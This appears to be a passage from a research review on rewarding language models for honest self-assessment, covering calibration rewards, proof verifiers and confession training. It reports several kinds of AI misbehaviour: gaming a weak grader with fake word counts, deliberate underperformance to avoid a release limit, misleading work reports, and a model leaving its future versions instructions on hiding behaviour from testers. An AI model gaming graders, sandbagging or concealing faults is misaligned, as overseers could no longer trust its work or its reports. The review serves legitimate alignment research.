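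Some evidence suggests that correction habits spread between subjects. Tsui's fine-tuning carried over to maths, and *ReflectRL* (2026) reports that training small models to diagnose and repair flawed maths solutions also improved their answers to science questions. But all of these tasks have answers that a program can check. The science gains may also come from better first answers rather than better checking, as gains did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested reflection on an open-ended task and reports systematic failures, though the researchers could still mark each item as a pass or a fail.

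A wrong calculation in maths often leads to a contradiction that a model can react to, but a plan that depends on an unreliable supplier can be internally consistent. Plans without a checkable result also lack the reliable grading that helped in maths, which training needs to distinguish repairs from cosmetic changes. If a lenient grader accepts both the flawed plan and the repaired one, SCoRe's bonus for the repair is zero. If the grader rejects the first plan but accepts a more persuasive version with the same flaw, the model gets the bonus for being persuasive.

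The poor results in maths are a reason for caution, because review should be easier when a problem has one right answer. Self-criticism could still be a useful habit for plans, since many parts of a plan can be checked even if the whole can't. An agent can telephone a supplier or test the slowest step of a program. Both bring in evidence from outside the model, which Huang and colleagues' models lacked when they reread their own answers.

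## Rewarding models for accurate self-assessment

SCoRe rewarded a model for improving its answer but did not require it to judge how good the answer was. Other training methods reward that judgement directly. In the simplest, the model states the probability that its answer is correct, and its reward depends on how well that probability matches the outcome.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Ordinary RL usually gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. They changed the reward to

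R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The term it subtracts is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

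The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the model's stated probability q equals p, the true probability that its answer is right, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p. That expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time, while judges who saw its finished work estimated its chance of success at 73% on average. Under RLCR, an agent with a 35% success rate would receive an average reward of 0.1225 per task if it always stated a confidence of 0.35, but about −0.022 if it always stated 0.73.

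Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training used only the Brier penalty, a model could avoid it entirely by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success would lose 0.2275 on average. Under RLCR, the deliberately wrong answer scores 0 and the honest attempt averages 0.1225. Damani and colleagues show that some other penalties would make the deliberately wrong answer score higher again. For example, a logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities but has no upper limit, and with it the honest attempt would average about −0.30.

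The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including maths and science ones.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUC |
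| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to training | Before RL | 39.7% | 53 points | 54% |
| Similar to training | Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% |
| Similar to training | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% |
| Six other sets | Before RL | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| Six other sets | Ordinary RL | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

A model could have closed the gap on the familiar questions by stating 62% confidence every time, but its AUC would then have been 50%. Its actual AUC of 69% shows that RLCR also taught the model something about which of its answers were wrong. On unfamiliar questions, the model kept this ability but was much less well calibrated. It was also still overconfident across separate attempts at the same question, where its average confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

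Damani and colleagues also trained models on maths problems, where RLCR reduced the gap from 26 points to 10 with almost no loss of accuracy. A separate model trained only to predict whether answers were right was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 78% compared with 67%), but it did worse on other subjects.

RLCR seems to improve the model's stated confidence more than its reasoning about the question. The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before it stated its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip this analysis, its accuracy hardly changed, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy on familiar questions grew only from 3 points to 9. When they asked a model trained with ordinary RL to write the same analysis, its gap shrank only from 37 points to 34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and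 asking a model to consider its uncertainty did little. The stated confidence can still help people get better answers, because accuracy was higher when the researchers sampled several answers and weighted each vote by the model's confidence than when they counted the votes equally.

In principle, the reward could also encourage an agent to check its plans. In the earlier example, a plan works half the time, checking it reduces the reward by 0.05, and the agent can repair 60% of flaws. If the grader catches every flaw, an agent that skips the check and honestly states 50% confidence earns an average of 0.25 under RLCR. An agent that checks knows whether its plan works, so it earns 1 for the 80% of plans that end up working and 0 for those it admits are broken, an average of 0.75 after the deduction for checking. Checking therefore raises the average reward by 0.50, compared with 0.25 under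 the ordinary reward.

A lenient grader undermines this. If it catches only 20% of hidden flaws, it accepts 90% of unchecked plans. An agent that skips the check and states 90% confidence earns 0.81, more than the 0.75 it would get by checking and disclosing. Training would then teach the agent to claim 90% confidence in plans that work half the time, and its record would look perfectly calibrated to anyone using the same grader. RLCR still lowers the catch rate above which checking earns more reward than skipping the check, from 50% to about 27%.

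### Teaching a solver to grade its own proofs

RLCR needs a way to tell whether an answer is right, which is harder to check for a mathematical proof than for a number in an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw scored 0. The verifier learned to describe any faults in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

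This meant the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier was used for both the reward and these ratings, so part of the improvement could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than writing more accurate critiques.

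The researchers then trained a solver to write proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but it didn't apply the same standard to its own work unprompted. Khullar and colleagues found models similarly lenient when rating work they had just produced.

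To correct it, Shao and colleagues rewarded the solver for both parts of its response:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-critique).

The verifier scores the proof, and the meta-verifier rates the critique. The accuracy term is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the solver's own score. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. The figures in the table are calculated as if the critique got full marks.

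| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's score for the proof | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A solver that finds a fatal flaw earns a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and 1 for repairing it, which encourages it to look for flaws while it can still fix them. RLCR provides a less direct incentive to improve the work.

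Admitting the flaw also doesn't lower the solver's score for the proof, because the verifier scores the proof and the self-critique separately. In the earlier checking example, though, an honest agent lost its whole reward by disclosing a flaw it couldn't repair. If the verifier misses a certain kind of fatal flaw with probability m, admitting the flaw earns the 0.24 with probability 1 − m, and denying it earns the 0.24 with probability m. Admitting the flaw therefore earns more on average when the verifier catches that kind of flaw more than half the time. Below that rate, training rewards the solver for claiming that a bad proof is correct.

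Given a large computing budget, the finished model started with 64 proofs for each problem, critiqued each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

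Shao and colleagues also tested self-assessment more directly on 31 harder olympiad problems, with 32 separate attempts at each. The proofs the model itself rated highest were much better than the average attempt, and the average improved as the model got more rounds to revise. However, the verifier that marked these proofs was their own and had also supplied the reward. The experiments don't show how much of the success came from rewarding accurate self-assessment, because they include no solver trained without that part of the reward.

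The method's largest risk is that the grader and solver come to miss the same errors. In each round of training, the solver started as a copy of the verifier. In the last two rounds, the models also labelled their own training data. They analysed each new proof several times and labelled it correct if no analysis found a fault that the meta-verification confirmed. A proof with a flaw that every analysis missed would therefore enter the training data as correct. In the researchers' quality checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but experts can check a proof step by step, which they often can't do with a research strategy or a business plan.

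### Confessions

Another approach is to ask the model what it did wrong after it finishes its work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model was asked for a report listing every instruction it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate grader scored this report for honesty and completeness. The score did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated could keep the reward for cheating and receive more for admitting it.

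The separation is meant to remove the usual reason to hide faults. If disclosing a flaw carries no penalty, knowing about it is no longer the disadvantage it was in the checking example. But the confession reward is mainly for reporting what the model already knows. An agent that didn't run a test can honestly say so, and this reward alone gives it little reason to run the test next time.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect rewarding honest confessions to work even when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward on average. Denying the cheat might also fool the confession grader half the time. But the model can easily admit the cheat by pointing to the offending line, which the grader can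 check without searching all of the code. If the confession grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to grade both a model's answers and its confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length. As training went on, the grader wrongly accepted the answers more often, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

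This result is encouraging for the use of fallible graders, but the task suited the method. The model had something to confess because its chain of thought acknowledged that its counts might not be exact, and a grader can easily check the length of a sentence the model has pointed out. Neither condition holds when a model has reasoned its way to a vague, convenient conclusion.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then failing to confess. OpenAI describes this figure as a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. The model therefore hid or overlooked about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the responses, or 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

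### What a model can't confess

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This suggests that few were deliberate lies, but motivated reasoning can produce the same kind of confusion. A coding agent that has persuaded itself that a failing test is unrelated to its work will sincerely report that the work is complete. The confession might still help by making the agent go through the instructions one by one, since Greenblatt's agents often recognised gaps when he asked about them directly.

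Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed an instruction, where previously it had often said it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training made little difference. Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release, giving it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. That motive is the most important part of the confession for detecting motivated reasoning.

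In another test with a similar result, Barak and colleagues gave a monitor either the model's confession or its chain of thought and asked it to detect, among other things, whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. They find this unsurprising because they designed confessions to report broken instructions, not hidden influences. They also warn that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and still not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

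A commenter on the version of the post that Barak and colleagues shared with other safety researchers made the stronger objection that a model may learn to confess what a human checker would have noticed, instead of what it knows. If it claims that everything is fine, checking that claim is as hard as checking the original work. The commenter expects confession training to help catch blatant cheating in the near future, but not to help much on tasks without clear standards or with AI systems far more capable than people.

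Another commenter argued, more optimistically, that models already contain an honest way of responding and training only has to strengthen it, so occasional mistakes by the grader shouldn't matter. A third replied that consistent mistakes are harmful, even if random ones might not be, because a model that imitates what a checker would conclude earns reward every time an honest model does, and also when the checker is wrong. This third argument seems right for tasks where graders share blind spots. On other tasks, varying the graders and what they know would make such imitation harder.

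Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A grader that rewards any plausible admission could make this worse, so developers have to measure false confessions as well as missed ones.

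### How far honesty training spreads

Training a model to admit small mistakes may make it more open about larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. They then gave the models hidden goals to pursue during longer tasks and questioned them afterwards. The models almost always revealed the goals, even when their instructions told them not to. But the instructions had stated the goals, so the models only had to repeat what they had read. A model may not be able to report a tendency it learned from reward as easily.

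*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models know little about their own tendencies. When researchers described a situation and asked models how they would behave, the answers barely correlated with their actual behaviour (0.04), and the models understated how often they would do harm. Asking which of two situations would more often lead them to misbehave raised the correlation to 0.22. But models did nearly as well (0.16) when asked about AI assistants in general, so this result may reflect general knowledge about AI. Confessions avoid part of the problem because they concern a specific answer that the model can reread.

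Honesty training could also change how a model does its work, because the same network produces both the confessions and the answers. The model might learn to notice faults earlier, or it might get worse at the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't damage or improve that work.

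None of this removes whatever leads models to hide mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly left instructions for its future versions on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers (Engadget, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). The disclosure shows that concealment remained a problem in a later OpenAI model, though it doesn't test confession training.

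### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A commenter on Byrnes's post about valence and belief proposed training AI systems to do well in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. The commenter also suggested finding which reasoning habits lead to good forecasts and rewarding those habits directly. A system that had to follow them might be less able to argue for a false conclusion, even under pressure to do so.

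Byrnes thought forecasting accuracy was a good goal to give an AI, though he wouldn't want it to be the only one. He considered the second suggestion partly redundant because, in the kind of AI he has in mind, a critic trained on forecasting results would learn to recognise good reasoning habits by itself.

Forecasting has an advantage over the other methods because forecasts are scored against facts that a persuasive argument can't change, such as last month's inflation figure. Training on forecasts can improve a system's reasoning as well as its reports, since a system that looks for evidence against its first guess should predict better. But many outcomes take years to arrive, and skill at predicting elections or prices may not carry over to judging an agent's own work. RLCR's weaker calibration on unfamiliar questions is a reason to doubt that it would carry over fully. An agent also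 has no stake in most public events, so a good forecasting record would not show that it judges its own plans fairly.

Rewarding agents for accurate forecasts about their own plans would address this directly, but an agent can influence whether its plan succeeds. If only the forecast earns reward, the agent does best by choosing plans that are certain to succeed or certain to fail. RLCR also rewards success, which removes the incentive to choose plans that will fail. An agent that can choose its own tasks might still pick easy ones, so someone else should set the tasks or reward difficult ones more.

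### Written norms

Developers can also state in writing how they want a model to reason. Byrnes suggested, only half joking, giving an AI a copy of *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef's book about seeing things as they are, and adjusting its motivation so that it would be excited to read the book. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid motivated reasoning and to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones.

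A model that met this standard would pass the swap test. The standard also applies to the reasoning itself, whereas a confession comes only after the work is done. But experiments with trained models suggest that putting a standard into words has only a weak effect on its own. Howe and Carroll found that reward could lead a model to find arguments for not following written rules, as did Khursheed and colleagues.

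Shao and colleagues instructed the solver to be honest about its proofs and rewarded it for assessing them accurately. They told it that it could present a proof with unresolved faults, and that the worst response was to claim that a wrong proof was right. They ended this passage with a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" They needed the reward because asking the solver to assess its proofs had achieved little. Damani and colleagues' instruction to analyse uncertainty had also achieved little.

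Behaviour after the constitution came out doesn't show whether the passage works. In Smyth and colleagues' later test, Claude Opus 5 gave misleading reports on 59% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest share of any model tested. Anthropic's models differ from the others in many ways besides the constitution, so the ranking can't be attributed to one passage. The high rate shows only that the norm was not enough by itself.

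Anthropic could measure the effect by running the swap test on copies of a model trained with and without the passage. Counting mentions of motivated reasoning would be a poor substitute, because a model can learn to write that it has considered whether it is biased without changing its conclusion.
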